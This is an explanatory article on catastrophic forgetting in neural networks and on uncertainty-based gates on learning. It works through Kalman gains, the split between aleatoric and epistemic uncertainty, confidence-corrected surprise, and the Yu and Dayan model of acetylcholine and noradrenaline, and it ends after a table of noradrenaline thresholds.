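# Uncertainty signals as gates on learning in artificial agents, and their models in the brain

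## Why networks forget and what a gate on learning could change

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, lasting loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. It occurs in artificial neural networks, the systems of adjustable numerical connections behind most current AI, and makes a trained network hard to update. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), when new data arrive, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, despite the expense.

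One family of remedies adds a gate on learning, which is any quantity that switches an update on or off or scales it. Many of these gates depend on the learner's own uncertainty, and their designers often cite the brain, where acetylcholine and noradrenaline appear to play a similar role. But learning should speed up under some kinds of uncertainty and slow down under others.

### Learning by small steps

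A network stores what it has learned in its weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit drives another. Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones. Calculus gives, for every weight, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. These slopes together form the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a short way against its slope, then repeats the process on the next batch of data, often many thousands of times. The learning rate fixes the length of the step:

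new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

This rule has no term for past data. If the current batch contains only examples of task B, every weight moves in the direction that lowers B's loss, even if that raises the loss on an earlier task A.

Take the smallest possible case, a network with one weight w, whose loss is half the squared distance between w and a target. The slope is then w − target, and the rule becomes

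w ← w + rate × (target − w)

Suppose task A has the target 1 and task B the target −1, and training on B starts at w = 1, with A fully learned. At a rate of 0.1, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to B's target, so the first step takes w to 0.8 and ten steps take it to about −0.30. At a rate of 0.01, ten steps take w only to about 0.81. The slower learner keeps most of A only because it has learned little of B. After about 105 steps it also reaches −0.30, and has lost as much of A as the faster learner had after ten.

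No gate could let the network do both of these tasks, because one weight can't hold two values. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of conflict as a minimal test, where task B reverses the answers that task A required for the same two inputs. Most real tasks conflict less completely, and adding a second weight is enough to show what changes when the conflict is only partial.

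Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 1 on the input (1, 0), and task B requires −1 on the input (1, 1). The weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = −2 solve both. The network starts at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, which solves A, and trains only on B. B's error has the same slope with respect to each weight, so training changes both equally and ends at w₁ = 0, w₂ = −1. This solves B, but the output on A falls from 1 to 0. A lower learning rate only delays this result. If w₁ is held fixed, however, w₂ moves to −2, which solves B without affecting A. A useful gate must therefore be selective, holding back the changes that damage A while letting through those that B can use instead.

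Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found the same pattern in a full-sized experiment on images of handwritten digits. Under plain gradient descent, learning the second task wiped out the first. When they held every weight near its old value with equal force, the network forgot much less of the first task but could not learn the second properly. It learned the second task while retaining the first only when they protected each weight according to its importance for the first task.

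### Why overwriting came as a surprise

Researchers in the 1980s knew that learning a new task would interfere somewhat with old ones. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi recount, Hinton and colleagues supposed in 1986 that this interference would be mild, because the many small updates for a new task might largely cancel out in their effect on old ones. But in 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on sums involving one and then on sums involving two, and it "catastrophically" forgot the sums involving one, as French (1999) summarizes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The problem was not limited to the small networks of that period. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, examined newer training methods and still found a trade-off between adapting to the new task and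 remembering the old.

Networks usually forget even when they have room for both A and B. If training mixes examples of the two, the same network learns both (the two-weight network above, for instance, settles at 1 and −2). But some networks do run out of room. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of 6 million weights on 17,000 word fragments per weight, until it had little spare capacity. After that, it could learn Spanish only by losing English.

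Whatever reduces forgetting also tends to reduce plasticity, the capacity of a learner, or of one connection, to change in response to new data. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma.

### How far a lower rate can go

In one respect, the two-weight example makes low learning rates look worse than they are. In a large network, many settings of the weights solve a task equally well, and the learning rate influences which of them training finds. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models, training the finished models further on narrower data, and compared the results at equal loss on the new data. The models trained with longer steps had lost more general ability. The paper's explanation is that drift in a model's internal features grows in proportion to step length, while the improvement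 in loss grows more slowly, so each unit of improvement comes with more drift at a high rate.

Any claim that a gate reduces forgetting depends on how much of that forgetting could be avoided without one. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning cut scores for general capabilities by 33.2 percentage points on average, but that figure doesn't show how much of the loss was avoidable. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) revisited published cases of severe forgetting and changed little besides the learning rate and the batch size. In one case, teaching a model to use software tools, the gentler settings scored about one point lower on the new task and more than nine points higher on the old ones.

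A low learning rate is a limited remedy for forgetting. On questions from the American bar examination, Joshi and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning gained only 7.3 points when it was allowed to lose at most 3 elsewhere, compared with 23.3 points when it lost 9.9. Marek and colleagues found that cutting the rate lengthens training in proportion, with diminishing returns in retention. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a model had to learn facts about invented authors. Its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 65.8% with a small constant rate and to 83.5% with an ordinary one, while its scores on older benchmarks fell by 1.5 and 9.6 points respectively. A gate therefore has to beat the best constant rate, chosen for both retention and gain, and it has most to offer on tasks where no constant rate does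 well on both.

### Where a gate can sit

A gate can act on the whole learner at a given moment, on a single weight, or on a single training example. Any of these gates can be hard, multiplying the update by 0 or 1, or soft, multiplying it by some other factor.

Prashant and colleagues built a soft gate on the whole learner. They show that the damage one training step can do to old tasks has an upper bound, whose main term is the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. Their schedule divides the learning rate by that square root, which keeps the term constant. A batch with a loss of 4 therefore gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1. On the invented authors, the model reached 83.3%, and its average score on the older benchmarks rose by 0.1 point. The result is impressive, but the comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because they tuned the rival methods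 only for accuracy on the new task. Joshi and colleagues blame this practice for much reported forgetting.

The loss here is an average of surprise, or how improbable the right answer was under the model's prediction, so the schedule slows learning when surprise is high. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy, 2025) describes a method that does the reverse. It also acts at particular moments, but a large error raises a multiplier on each unit's incoming weights, which enlarges the updates. Both methods are meant to protect old knowledge when the task changes, but they can't both be right for every kind of surprise.

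A gate on individual weights determines where in the network learning happens, and it can work without blocking change completely. If w₁ in the earlier example moves at a hundredth of the rate of w₂, training on B ends with w₁ near 0.98 and w₂ near −1.98, because w₂ makes nearly all of the change needed to remove the error. Where no other weight can make that change, a gate that only slows learning delays the damage but doesn't prevent it, as the 105 steps showed. Kirkpatrick and colleagues use a slightly different method. They add a penalty, which they liken to a spring, that pulls each important weight back toward its old value for as long as the new training lasts.

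The third place for a gate is the training example or, in a language model, the single token (a word or fragment of one). Prashant and colleagues tested a hard gate, which drops tokens whose loss exceeds a threshold, and a soft gate, which reduces the contribution of tokens the model rated improbable. Models trained with either gate forgot less than those trained with ordinary fine-tuning. But the surprising tokens were the names and facts the model was meant to learn, so on the invented authors it scored 53.8% with the hard gate, barely above the untrained model, and 62.5% with the soft one.

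### The brain as a model

Much of the inspiration for these designs comes from neuromodulators, chemicals released widely in the brain that change how neurons respond and how readily their connections change. The most relevant here are dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine and noradrenaline. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (2025) reviews all four as models for machine learning and notes that healthy people rarely show anything like catastrophic forgetting. It also warns against assigning one job to each chemical, since several may contribute to the same task. In its simplest form, a signal that reaches many neurons at once resembles a gate on the whole learner. It can control when learning happens, but another mechanism must determine which connections change.

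### What counts as a new task

Whether a gate appears to work depends heavily on the test. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings by what the network must work out after training. In task-incremental learning, the network is always told which task it faces. In domain-incremental learning, it isn't told, but it doesn't need to be, because the possible answers are the same in every task, as when a driver meets new weather. In class-incremental learning, the network must tell apart all the classes from all the tasks, including classes that never appeared together in training.

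Most experiments build their tasks from ordinary image collections. Permuted MNIST, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues used, takes the MNIST images of handwritten digits and shuffles the pixels of every image, with one fixed random shuffle per task. Every task includes all ten digits, so the benchmark fits most naturally under domain-incremental learning, although *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) points out that researchers can also run it in the other settings. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias note that it has gone out of favour as too artificial.

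Split benchmarks divide the classes among tasks instead. Split MNIST has five tasks of two digits each. In the task-incremental version, the network is given the two options, such as 0 and 1, and chooses between them. In the domain-incremental version, it might classify a digit as even or odd. In the class-incremental version, it must identify the digit from all ten. Split CIFAR-100 does the same with a hundred classes of small colour photographs, but the number of classes per task varies between studies. The 2022 comparison used ten tasks of ten classes, while *Incremental Task Learning with Incremental Rank Updates* (2022) used twenty tasks of five, so scores under the same benchmark name may not be comparable.

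The comparison by van de Ven and colleagues gave these final accuracies on Split MNIST, averaged over all five tasks:

| Training method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another, no protection | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| Protection of important weights (Kirkpatrick and colleagues) | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
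| All tasks mixed together | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

Protecting weights scored about 20% in the final column, which is what a network would score if it had retained only the last pair of digits. The same method scored almost perfectly in the first column, but that column is an easy test. When the task is given, a separate small network can be used for each one, which rules out forgetting. That arrangement scored 99.6% in the 2022 comparison.

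### Replay, the main alternative

Replay mixes old examples, or imitations of them, into the training on new ones. A gate changes how far the weights move, whereas replay puts the old tasks back into the loss, so the gradient again helps preserve them. In the 2022 comparison, replay was the only strategy among the best in all three settings. Its lead in the class-incremental setting probably comes from letting the network compare classes from different tasks during training, which protecting old weights does not do.

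Replay's weakness is that it needs old data. *SPARS* (2026), a paper on a rival method, counts replay among the most effective strategies but notes that limits on memory or privacy can rule it out. The original training data of most language models are also at least partly secret. Language models can get around this by generating text that resembles their training data. Marek and colleagues found that such self-generated samples nearly eliminated forgetting in models with spare capacity and allowed fast training at high learning rates. This leaves fewer cases in which a gate is the only option. A gate can also be combined with replay. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues present their gain mechanism as an addition to replay, aimed at the temporary drop in performance on old tasks that occurs just after a task switch, even when all the old data remain in the mix.

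## Which kinds of uncertainty should speed learning and which should slow it

A learner can make a large error because it has seen too little data, because the world has changed, or because outcomes are partly random. It should learn faster in the first two cases and more slowly in the third. The schedule of Prashant and colleagues shrinks updates when errors are large, and the mechanism of Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues enlarges them, so each suits only some causes of error. The reasons for speeding or slowing learning are easiest to see in a learner that estimates a single number, because its best learning rate has an exact formula.

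### The best learning rate for a single number

Suppose a learner wants to know the average reward from pressing a lever. Its current estimate is probably a little wrong, and its own variance is the squared distance it expects, on average, between the estimate and the truth. Each reward equals the true average plus random noise, and the noise variance is the average squared size of that noise. After each reward, the learner moves its estimate by a fraction k of the error:

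new estimate = old estimate + k × (reward − old estimate)

The error in the new estimate is (1 − k) times the old estimate's error plus k times the noise. These two parts are independent, so the variance of the new estimate is

(1 − k)² × own variance + k² × noise variance

A small k keeps most of the old error, and a large k lets in most of the noise. The best compromise lies where the slope of this expression with respect to k is zero:

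k = own variance / (own variance + noise variance)

This fraction is called the Kalman gain, after the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements. An update with this gain shrinks the learner's own variance to (1 − k) times its old value.

If the variance of the learner's estimate starts at 4 and the noise variance is 1, the first gain is 4/5, or 0.80. The first update reduces the estimate's variance to 0.8, so the second gain is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, and the third is 0.31. If the noise variance is 16 instead, the first gain is 4/20, or 0.20.

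The true average may also drift at random between presses. The variance of this drift adds to the learner's own variance before each reward, which keeps the learner's variance from shrinking to zero. When the drift and noise variances are both 1, the learner's own variance before a reward settles at 1.62, the positive solution of v = v/(v + 1) + 1, and the gain settles at 0.62. The table shows the gains for four learners whose own variance starts at 4.

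| Noise variance | Drift variance | First gain | Second gain | Third gain | Long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The learning rate depends only on the ratios between the variances. As *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* points out, the variance of the learner's initial estimate relative to the noise variance determines the first learning rate, and the drift variance relative to the noise variance determines the learning rate it eventually settles at.

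The variances fix these gains in advance, so a reward far from the estimate gets the same gain as one close to it. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, describe this as a general problem with Bayesian learners that assume a stable world, because they grow more certain at every step, however surprising the data. To respond to a sudden change, a learner needs a separate mechanism that detects the change and raises the learner's own variance. If that variance is reset to 4 while the noise variance is 1, the gain goes back up to 0.80.

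People and animals seem to adjust their learning in roughly this way. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) reviews several experiments in which people learned faster when their own estimates were uncertain and more slowly when outcomes were more variable. In *Uncertainty in action-value estimation affects both action choice and learning rate* (Funamizu, Ito and colleagues, 2012), five rats chose between two holes that gave food with different probabilities. The probabilities changed once a rat had mostly settled on the better hole. The model that best fitted the rats' choices kept a full probability distribution for each hole and learned faster when that distribution was wide. This evidence is indirect, because Bayesian models of this kind learn faster from a wide distribution by design. But the rats also reacted differently to the same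 recent rewards early and late in a block of trials, a finding that doesn't depend on the model.

### Two pairs of terms that do not match

The noise variance measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and remains however much data the learner collects. The learner's own variance measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the learner's ignorance and can shrink with more data. Many psychologists and economists call the first "risk" and the second "estimation uncertainty" or "ambiguity". The boundary between them depends on what the learner observes. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an extra feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a lever that pays out on alternate days looks random to a learner that doesn't track the day.

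Neuroscientists often use the terms expected and unexpected uncertainty instead. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of predictions while the situation stays the same. Unexpected uncertainty arises when outcomes are so surprising under the current model that the situation seems to have changed. Yu and Dayan linked expected uncertainty to acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty to noradrenaline.

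Researchers who build artificial learners tend to merge the distinction between expected and unexpected uncertainty with the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, treat expected uncertainty as aleatoric and unexpected uncertainty as epistemic. Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025), in *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, also equate expected with aleatoric uncertainty, but equate unexpected uncertainty with volatility, how fast or how often the underlying situation changes.

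The pairs answer separate questions. "Aleatoric" and "epistemic" describe where the uncertainty comes from, while "expected" and "unexpected" describe whether the learner has allowed for it. All four combinations occur:

| | The learner has allowed for it | The learner has not allowed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | A coin that the learner knows to be fair | A lever that pays at random, though the learner thinks it always pays |
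| Epistemic | A new coin, before the first toss | A familiar rule that someone has just reversed |

The usual equation covers only the fair coin and the reversed rule. The learner should learn quickly about the new coin, even though nothing unexpected has happened, because its estimate is very uncertain. The first gain in the earlier example was 0.80 for the same reason. The unreliable lever does produce unexpected outcomes, but the learner should respond by raising its estimate of the noise and learning more slowly.

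*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that Yu and Dayan's scheme doesn't explicitly separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and treats epistemic uncertainty as either expected or unexpected. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, use three categories instead of two. In their task, people chose among six options whose chances of paying out sometimes jumped. Even someone who knew the current chances faced risk. Not knowing them added estimation uncertainty, and the jumps added unexpected uncertainty.

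*Making predictions in a changing world* (O'Reilly, 2013) explains that evidence of a change raises estimation uncertainty, because the learner has seen few outcomes from the new situation. This link makes it easy to equate the two, but the uncertainty rises only after the evidence arrives. After a long stable period, the learner's own variance is close to zero, and it is still close to zero when the rule reverses. A gate that measures only epistemic uncertainty therefore stays almost shut just when it should open.

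Volatility fits neither pair well. In the drifting example, the learner knows the drift variance in advance, and no amount of data would let it predict the next movement, so the drift looks both expected and aleatoric. Yet the drift raises the long-run gain from 0 to 0.62. Random movement in the underlying quantity is a reason to keep learning fast, unlike randomness in the outcomes, which calls for slower learning.

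### Telling change from noise

In practice a learner has to infer both variances from its errors. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, show that this is hard because volatility and noise both make outcomes more variable, and so errors larger, but call for opposite changes in the learning rate. A learner can tell them apart by comparing successive outcomes, which volatility makes more correlated and noise makes less correlated. For instance, the rewards 5, 5, 5, 9, 5, 5 suggest noise, while 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 suggest a change in the underlying reward.

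However, the two sequences are identical when the 9 arrives, so a gate that acts on a single outcome has to rely on what the learner already believes about how noisy the situation is and how often it changes. Piray and Daw built a learner that estimates both from the whole series. In simulations, its learning rate rose with volatility and fell with noise, as it should. But when they removed its ability to detect noise, it mistook noise for volatility. They suggest that something similar happens in anxiety, although Bruckner and colleagues describe the evidence on anxiety and learning rates as mixed.

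Bruckner and colleagues also describe a simpler model that handles sudden changes. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate c, the probability that a change has just occurred, and combines it with the Kalman gain g:

learning rate = c + g − c × g

The learning rate is 1 when a change is certain, so the learner keeps nothing of its old estimate, and it equals the Kalman gain when a change is impossible.

Suppose the learner predicts 0 and believes that one outcome in ten follows a change, after which any value between −20 and 20 is equally likely. The model then gives these learning rates:

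| Noise variance | Own variance | Rate after an error of 1 | Rate after an error of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.995 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The learners in the top two rows have the same Kalman gain, 0.20, and respond almost identically to a small error. After an error of 5, the learner in the quiet setting almost completely discards its old estimate, while the learner in the noisy setting hardly changes its learning rate. O'Reilly makes the general point that a given deviation is weaker evidence of change when the learner expects more noise.

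### Equal surprise, opposite responses

A common measure of surprise is the logarithm of one over the probability the learner gave the outcome, so an outcome with a probability of 0.1 carries 3.3 bits of surprise.

A biased coin has landed heads in 90% of its tosses so far, and a learner uses this share as its estimate of the probability of heads. The next toss is tails, which has a surprise of 3.3 bits. If the learner has seen 10 tosses, its estimate should fall from 90% to 82%. If it has seen 1,000, the estimate should fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The surprise is the same in both cases, but the right update is about 90 times larger in the first.

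A lever has paid out in 90% of many presses when somebody reverses the rule, so that it now pays out 10% of the time. The first failure carries 3.3 bits, the same as tails from the well-known coin. If the learner believes that a reversal happens about once in 100 presses, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a reversal at about 8% after one failure, 45% after two in a row and 88% after three. A learner that thinks reversals happen once in 10,000 presses needs five failures in a row to become about as confident. The learner should therefore adjust its estimate only slightly after the first failure, but abandon it after a run of failures.

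A television that shows one of ten channels at random also produces 3.3 bits of surprise, but it keeps doing so with every picture. This is a version of the noisy television, a thought experiment that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) credits to Burda and colleagues (2018). In the original, which is about curiosity, an agent rewarded for large prediction errors may stay in front of the screen because its errors there never go away. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds a version in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Half of the cells each show 200 random black-or-white pixels, redrawn on every visit. The best prediction for each pixel is halfway between black and white, so the total error can't fall below about 7.07, however long the agent trains.

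The same source of noise would also keep a gate open indefinitely if its learning rate rises with error. Each update would change the network's weights without improving any prediction, and could damage any older tasks stored in the same weights. A learner that follows the Kalman gain avoids this because the variance of its estimate falls with each picture while the noise variance stays the same, so its updates shrink toward zero.

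Finally, suppose an image classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.1% for a picture labeled "dog". Suppose also that 2% of labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over nine other classes. If the classifier's probabilities are reliable, there is about a 31% chance that the picture shows a dog. The label is probably a mistake, so the model should learn little from it. If someone has just redefined the classes, the same label should change the model a great deal, even though it is equally surprising. Language models face a similar problem when training text contradicts a confident prediction.

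Bruckner and colleagues discuss a related case, in which the learner is unsure what it is looking at. Someone who can't tell which of two similar pastries they have eaten should learn less from its taste, because they might credit the wrong one. In the Kalman gain, a doubtful label or an ambiguous picture raises the noise variance for that one observation. A gate on single training examples could take this into account, but only with an estimate of how reliable each example is.

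### Why predictive entropy cannot separate ignorance from noise

Many designs compute predictive entropy before the model receives the answer. Predictive entropy measures how spread out the model's predicted probabilities are. It is the average surprise of the possible answers, weighted by their predicted probabilities. It is zero when the model is certain and highest when it gives every answer the same probability. Calculating it takes little compute because it needs only one prediction from one model.

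Predictive entropy can be the same whether or not there is anything left to learn. Suppose a learner knows that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails, but doesn't know which. It predicts heads with a probability of 50% for both coins, so both predictions have an entropy of one bit. The learner has nothing to learn from tossing the fair coin, but after one toss of the other coin it can predict every later toss. The right learning rates are therefore 0 for the fair coin and 1 for the other, and no formula that uses only predictive entropy can produce both.

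The Kalman filter has the same property. The spread of its predictions depends on the sum of the noise variance and the variance of the filter's own estimate, but the gain depends on their ratio. An estimate variance of 4 with a noise variance of 1 gives the same predictive entropy as an estimate variance of 1 with a noise variance of 4, but the gain is 0.80 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) notes the same limitation in language models, where predictive entropy doesn't distinguish uncertainty about facts from the ordinary variety of possible wordings.

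Predictive entropy can also miss a change. A model that has learned a rule well makes confident predictions, so its entropy is still low when the rule is reversed. Only the outcome reveals the change, and entropy doesn't take the outcome into account. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues nevertheless use the entropy of the network's output to represent unexpected uncertainty, the suspicion that the rules have changed. This may still work if the change brings unfamiliar inputs that make the network's predictions less confident.

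Separating ignorance from noise takes more than one prediction, so the standard method combines the predictions of several possible models and splits the entropy of the result into two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the models' individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the remainder, which measures how much the models disagree. The entropy is entirely epistemic for the trick coin, where one model predicts heads with certainty and the other tails, and entirely aleatoric for the fair coin, where every model predicts a 50% chance of heads.

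In large networks, researchers usually estimate the disagreement by training an ensemble of separate networks. But *Position* (2026) points out that an ensemble can reveal only conflicts among the hypotheses it contains, not ignorance about those it lacks. The paper also finds that measured epistemic uncertainty tends to rise when aleatoric uncertainty rises, so a gate that opens on disagreement may be responding partly to noise. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that under some training conditions the disagreement can fall to zero while real ignorance remains. Under others, it mainly reflects the networks' random initial weights.

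Young also shows that epistemic uncertainty is not always a reason to learn from the available data. In one of the paper's examples, the learner wants to predict a fixed but unknown label in one place, but all its training examples come from another place, where the labels are fair coin flips. A single observation in the first place would reveal the label, but no amount of data from the second helps. A gate that opened because of this uncertainty would make large updates in response to coin flips. The gate should open for uncertainty that the next observation can reduce.

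### Correcting surprise for confidence

Faraji and colleagues propose a measure that uses both the outcome and the learner's confidence. They begin with a set of possible models of the world and a belief, which assigns a probability to each. When an outcome arrives, they work out the belief that a learner with no prior opinion would form from that outcome alone. The confidence-corrected surprise is the distance between the two beliefs, using a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

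surprise = sum over models of belief × log(belief / belief from the outcome alone)

This measure combines two older ones: the improbability of the outcome and the amount by which Bayes' rule would change the belief. It adds a correction that makes surprise larger when the learner is committed to a few models. It is also available before learning takes place, which matters for a gate. The paper notes that the brain's electrical response to a surprising event appears within 400 milliseconds.

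The paper illustrates the measure with colleagues waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One gives 75% to the view that candidate 1 will win and 25% to the view that candidate 2 will. Another has no opinion and gives each of the four views 25%. Both put candidate 2's chances at 25%, so their ordinary surprise would be equal if candidate 2 won. If each view leaves a 10% chance that somebody else wins, the confidence-corrected surprise at that result is 2.01 (in natural logarithms) for the committed colleague and 1.19 for the one without an opinion.

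The learning rule based on this measure, which the paper calls SMiLe (surprise minimization learning), blends the outcome with the old belief:

new belief ∝ (probability of the outcome under each model)^γ × (old belief)^(1 − γ)

The parameter γ sets how far the belief may move, from 0, where the learner ignores the outcome, to 1, where it discards everything it believed before. The rule allows larger movements when surprise is higher. A constant, m, describes how readily the learner changes its beliefs.

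Under the Kalman gain, by contrast, a more confident learner moves less. The two methods differ because the Kalman filter rules out sudden jumps, whereas SMiLe allows for the learner's whole model being wrong. The table of learning rates in the section on change and noise shows how both can be right. With a noise variance of 1, the confident learner (own variance 0.25) responds to an error of 1 with a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.80 for the uncertain learner (own variance 4). After an error of 5, the confident learner's rate is higher, at 0.995 compared with 0.83. Confidence should make a learner learn less from small errors and more from large ones, provided that the large ones are not just bad data. A wrong label given to a confident model would produce a very high confidence-corrected surprise, and SMiLe would learn a lot from it unless its models allowed for wrong labels.

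Faraji and colleagues first tested the SMiLe rule on estimating a number from noisy observations. The number stayed constant for about 15 observations on average and then jumped, and the noise had a standard deviation of 4. In this task γ is the learning rate, and it increases with the size of the error relative to the noise. With m at 0.1, an error of 4 gives a rate of 0.22 and an error of 16 gives 0.67. SMiLe made smaller errors than any constant learning rate. Except when jumps were very rare, it also performed nearly as well as a more elaborate Bayesian method that must be given the frequency of jumps.

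However, this test provides little evidence about the correction for confidence, because the learner's confidence never changes. Its own variance starts out equal to the noise variance, and the rule keeps it there. Surprise therefore depends only on the error and the noise level, which the learner must be given in advance. The learner also never becomes steadier during long quiet periods, which fits the paper's finding that its estimates vary too much when the number rarely moves.

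In a second test, an agent using SMiLe explored 16 rooms whose layout switched between two arrangements without warning. Here the agent's confidence could change. After each switch, surprise rose and the agent quickly learned the current layout. An ordinary Bayesian learner, which assumed a single stable layout, learned an average of the two. A third method kept a separate record for each layout and estimated which one applied. It took about ten times as long as SMiLe to reach the same accuracy, but eventually it adapted faster and more accurately after each switch.

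In the maze test, SMiLe adapts by discarding what it had learned about the previous layout, so it has to learn that layout again when it returns. The Kalman gain likewise treats the old value of a quantity as out of date once the quantity has moved. But in continual learning, the network will usually need the old task again. A high learning rate after a change of task is right for learning the new task, but it also speeds up forgetting unless something else directs the updates away from the weights that the old task needs.

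## Acetylcholine and noradrenaline as uncertainty signals in the brain

Experiments show fairly clearly that acetylcholine and noradrenaline both affect learning. The evidence is much weaker for Yu and Dayan's theory that acetylcholine tracks expected uncertainty and noradrenaline tracks unexpected uncertainty. Hardly any experiments test whether either chemical protects old memories.

### Where the chemicals come from and what they do

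The cortex gets most of its acetylcholine from the basal forebrain, a set of cell clusters deep in the front of the brain. The cortex's noradrenaline comes mainly from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster in the brainstem. Fibres from both regions also reach the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form memories of events.

Acetylcholine and noradrenaline have similar effects on the cortex. Yu and Dayan report in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (2005) that each weakens the signals that pass between cortical neurons, including those that carry expectations, while sparing or strengthening signals from the senses. Each also promotes plasticity. When researchers deplete either chemical in animals, new experience changes the cortex less. When they raise the level of either one during a sensory stimulus, the cortex can reorganize, although the results for noradrenaline are mixed.

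Prince, Bacon and colleagues (2021), in *Separable actions of acetylcholine and noradrenaline on neuronal ensemble formation*, compared the two chemicals directly in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated the pathway into a region called CA3, where groups of strongly connected neurons probably store memories. By the fourth pulse in a rapid series, a drug that mimics acetylcholine had reduced the excitatory currents by about a third and the inhibitory currents by about 70%. Noradrenaline hardly changed the excitatory currents but reduced the inhibitory ones by about 30%. Both chemicals therefore shifted the balance toward excitation, which makes it easier for connections between CA3 neurons to change. Only acetylcholine made the neurons more excitable and weakened the connections among them. In the paper's simulations, these extra effects let the network store more memories that shared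 neurons.

The two systems also differ in how precisely they target the brain. Noradrenaline neurons in the locus coeruleus tend to fire together, whereas acetylcholine neurons vary more in their behaviour, and single ones can supply particular areas of cortex. Yu and Dayan therefore see noradrenaline as better suited to a general alarm, and think acetylcholine might track several uncertainties at once.

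### How Yu and Dayan's model works

Yu and Dayan built their model around a task in which a light appears on the left or the right. Before each light, a person sees several arrows of different colours. Only one colour predicts where the light will appear, and that arrow points the wrong way on a fixed share of trials. The others point left or right at random. Occasionally, without warning, the experimenter makes a different colour the predictive one and gives it a new error rate.

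An exact solution would need a probability for every combination of colour and error rate. Yu and Dayan consider this too demanding for the brain, so their model assumes one relevant colour at a time and tracks two uncertainties about it. Acetylcholine represents the estimated share of trials on which the arrow of that colour is wrong. Noradrenaline represents the probability that the colour is no longer the relevant one. The model must also store the colour and the number of trials since it became relevant, which Yu and Dayan assign to the prefrontal cortex.

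Both uncertainties make the arrow less trustworthy. In the model, trust in the arrow is proportional to

(1 − acetylcholine) × (1 − noradrenaline)

For an arrow that is wrong 30% of the time but certainly still relevant, this gives a trust of 0.7. If noradrenaline then rises to 0.8, trust falls to 0.14. Experimenters can estimate trust from reaction times, because people respond faster to a light when an arrow they trust has pointed to its side.

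When the arrow is wrong, the person has to decide whether it has made one of its usual errors or has stopped being relevant. An irrelevant arrow points at random, so it is wrong half the time. A relevant arrow is wrong with the probability that acetylcholine represents. If noradrenaline stands for the probability of a change just before the error, Bayes' rule makes a change the likelier explanation when

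0.5 × noradrenaline > acetylcholine × (1 − noradrenaline)

This rearranges to the condition in Yu and Dayan's paper:

noradrenaline > acetylcholine / (0.5 + acetylcholine)

Acetylcholine therefore sets the threshold that noradrenaline must pass before the model infers a change. The table shows this threshold for three error rates, and how many errors in a row would make a change the more likely explanation if the relevant colour changes once every 200 trials on average.

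| Usual error rate (acetylcholine) | Noradrenaline threshold | Errors in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 2 |
| 15% | 0.23 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 9 |

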